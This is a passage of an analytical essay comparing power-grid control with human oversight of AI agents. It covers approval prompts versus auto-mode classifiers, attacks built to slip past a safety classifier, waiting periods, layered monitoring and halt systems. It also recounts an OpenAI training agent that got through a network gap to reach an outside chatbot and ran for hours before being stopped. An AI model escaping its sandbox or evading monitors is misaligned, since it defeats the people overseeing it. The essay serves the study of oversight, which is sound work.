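The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Bainbridge would have expected this from people monitoring a process in which almost nothing happens.

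The study probably makes human review look worse than it is. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was about to remove the prompts it was testing. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

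Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behavior, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In a separate test, the improved classifier still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to get past it.

None of these figures measures how long people spend on a decision. Anthropic writes that the prompts ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If a developer spent two minutes on each of 100 prompts, the same time PJM's dispatchers have, the reviews would take three hours and 20 minutes. Hardly anyone can be spending that long, and the falling catch rate suggests that people hurry, but direct evidence is missing.

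People review bigger decisions more closely. Users approve 97% of the prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. PJM's dispatchers likewise chose something other than the base case almost half the time. With a plan, a reviewer can disagree with the method or the order of the work before the agent has done anything.

The grid was a poor guide to how long human approval would last for AI agents. In 2020, PJM announced a plan to automate approval, and dispatchers were very likely still approving cases in 2026. In Claude Code, approval of individual actions stopped being the default for millions of sessions within a week of the change being announced. It lasted longer for large companies, where Anthropic left auto mode optional at first so that administrators could review the change.

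### When waiting costs more than an error

Agents have spread fastest in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million agent actions Anthropic sampled from business customers. One possible reason is that programmers notice delays directly, because the agent sits idle until they answer. An equally good explanation is that software is easy to test and changes to it are easy to undo.

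Longer jobs give a slightly better test, because each extra step adds another wait. In the same sample, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of the actions in the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. Anthropic suggests that the complex tasks may also have come from more experienced users.

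However, agents don't always have the most freedom where delay does the most harm. Anthropic had Claude score groups of actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Cryptocurrency trading, where seconds can matter, scored 7.7 for autonomy, and sending meeting reminders scored almost the same, at 7.6. Retrieving patients' medical records, which a doctor may well need in a hurry, scored 4.4 for risk and only 3.2 for autonomy. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own coding but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

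A simple calculation makes sense of this pattern. Reviewing an action is worthwhile if the time it takes costs less than:

chance of harm × chance that the reviewer catches it × cost of the harm

Suppose one command in 10,000 would do $10,000 of damage and the reviewer catches 13.6% of such commands. Each review then saves about 14 cents on average. A review that takes ten seconds of a programmer's time costs 28 cents at $100 an hour, so it isn't worth doing. If the agent is working on a live customer database, where such a command would do $1 million of damage, each review saves $13.60 on average and is clearly worthwhile.

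With a classifier in place, the human reviewer makes only the six extra catches in 1,053. The saving in the million-dollar case drops to 57 cents, which still just covers the cost. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. The prediction from the grid should therefore compare the harm from delay with the harm from an error. Britain's experience fits this version too. Choosing the wrong 50 MW battery costs a little money, while setting the wrong limit on a power line can cause a blackout, and engineers kept the decision about limits longer.

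### Who keeps the slow work?

People have kept some slow work that no rule or technical reason required them to keep. The longest stretches that agents worked alone grew smoothly across model releases. They should have jumped with each new model if only the models' abilities had limited them, so Anthropic concluded that people were giving its models less freedom than they could handle. Habit and lack of trust evidently matter too, and so, probably, does people's wish to do the interesting parts themselves.

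Such reluctance can fade quickly. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies.

Companies have started to write rules for training and designing AI as the machines become able to do that work. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues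 any of its most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These rules are consistent with the prediction, but a company can write a rule for any decision it wants people to make and drop the rule later. A harder test will come when a rule lapses and machines are good enough to make the decision it covered. If people still make that decision themselves, the prediction is wrong.

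### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for slower improvement in AI so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His follow-up essay proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod", after the devices that slow a nuclear reaction (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

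Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait could become longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The company has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI*).

In control terms, a waiting period restores some separation between two layers that are merging. Without it, a model could begin improving its successor before people had learned how the model itself behaves. As with the two control loops, whether the wait is long enough depends on the lag, which here is the time it takes to discover a new model's serious faults. A wait of 14 days is generous if the faults appear within two days, but even 90 days is barely enough if they take three months.

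Britain waits at least ten weeks between cuts in minimum inertia, about as long as the wait Amodei suggests. But NESO can reverse a cut if problems appear, so its wait is part of a test. A wait that ends on a fixed date, regardless of what people have found, is less useful.

A wait also delays progress by less than its length might suggest, because research continues with the previous model. Leaving out other effects:

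total delay = number of new models × length of wait × share of research speed lost

Suppose research with the older model goes 70% as fast as with the new one. Each 60-day wait then delays progress by 18 days, and six generations of models add up to a delay of 108 days instead of 360. Gould and Bostock used a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and 14-day waits by 37. Both results depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI will speed up research. But the reason the delays are small, that research continues with the older model, is convincing as long as each new model is only slightly better than the last.

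The sharpest critics want AI development to stop completely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, expects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement.

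In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. One country can slow down and stay ahead if this takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten. The grid's experience is of little help here, because a grid operator has no rival in its own area and so loses nothing to a competitor by waiting.

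### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

A waiting period slows the training layer, while a halt system is meant for emergencies in the layer of single actions. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself breaks down. The delay comes from stored copies of the permission each job needs to keep running, and OpenAI is working to eliminate that delay, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

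An event on September 20, 2026, suggests that the machinery for halting an agent is the smaller part of the problem. An agent in training got through a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating the alert three minutes later. But the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it (also reported in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). A 35-second halt would have been less than half a percent of that time.

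People evidently needed most of that time to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, had set a rule for the most serious alerts that staff are expected to pause the job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was one of those, staff took several times as long as the rule allowed.

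An agent acting once every five seconds takes 1,800 actions in two and a half hours. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem. At the same pace, a group of that size would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds after the halt order.

OpenAI has since automated part of the decision. When its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, they page the security staff and stop the job. People chose the condition for stopping beforehand, as they did for the grid's relays and the trading pause in the flash crash.

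The monitoring has its own layers, which resemble primary and secondary control. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step as it generates text. They pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events and alert people if necessary. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

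Research is also much easier to halt than a grid, where operators can pause only the market. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and the pause mainly hurt OpenAI itself. AI agents will be harder to stop once hospitals or power companies rely on them from hour to hour.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever give up the most important decisions. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some people at Anthropic expect humans to let superintelligent AI make decisions for them, and often favor the idea. The article also cited earlier comments by Amodei about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended human control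 without naming Anthropic.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and that an AI system driving a car is very different from one governing society. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its article.

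Amodei's distinction is close to the one between making individual decisions and having authority over goals, and Britain's battery dispatch partly supports it. There is also a case for handing over more to AI agents, since insisting on human decisions cost money on the British grid and could lead to deaths in medicine.

But a car is an easy example, because the passenger chooses the destination. It is harder to classify an AI system that recommends how much reserve a grid should hold, or one that drafts rules for other AI systems. A person may sign the result but have had little influence on it, which is also the risk in California's outage reviews.

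OpenAI has proposed a way to keep people's understanding from falling too far behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show that their safeguards work before going beyond each limit. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said exactly where the threshold would be or how a company would pass the check.

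### Where the comparison fails

Dispatch has a clear objective. Engineers may argue about the value of reserves, but once they have settled it, anyone can check whether one solution costs less than another. An agent's user often hasn't settled what they want. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to let the user choose between approaches (35% of cases), and in another 13% it needed to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Unlike dispatchers, users would therefore have a reason to stay involved in whole tasks even if agents never made a mistake.

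The agent also helps decide when a person gets involved. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. On the grid, people write the conditions for intervention in advance, such as the list of situations in which a Texas operator should start an extra dispatch run. An agent that asks at the wrong moments could leave its user out of important decisions without breaking any rule.

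Engineers understand a power grid far better than anyone understands a language model. They can calculate how much the flow on a line will change when a plant raises its output, and they can prove that a slow enough AGC is stable. For OpenAI, comparable arguments about AI are still a goal, because each new level of ability brings behavior that earlier models did not have. OpenAI also thinks it is too early to rely on training alone to prevent harm during research, so it confines the models. A generator can fail to follow an instruction, but it can't look for a way around a limit, as the agent did in September.

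The most serious difference is that AI agents can work in the slow layers as well as the fast ones. Machines took over frequency control because they were faster than people, but people kept a place in the system because for decades they were better at work that needed an hour's thought. AI agents can spend hours on research, write software and draft rules, so no kind of work is protected from automation merely because it is slow. Unlike a governor, which can't redesign the power station, a model that does AI research can also change the layer above it by helping to determine what its successor will be like. The usual analysis of layered control assumes that slow layers set targets for fast ones, but with AI the influence runs in both directions.

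Grid operators also change more slowly than AI companies. Texas took more than seven years to combine energy and reserves in one calculation, while Anthropic began applying its new default a week after announcing it. The grid's long stable periods between changes were due in large part to procedures that AI companies mostly don't have, so those periods are a poor guide to how long people will keep approving what agents do.
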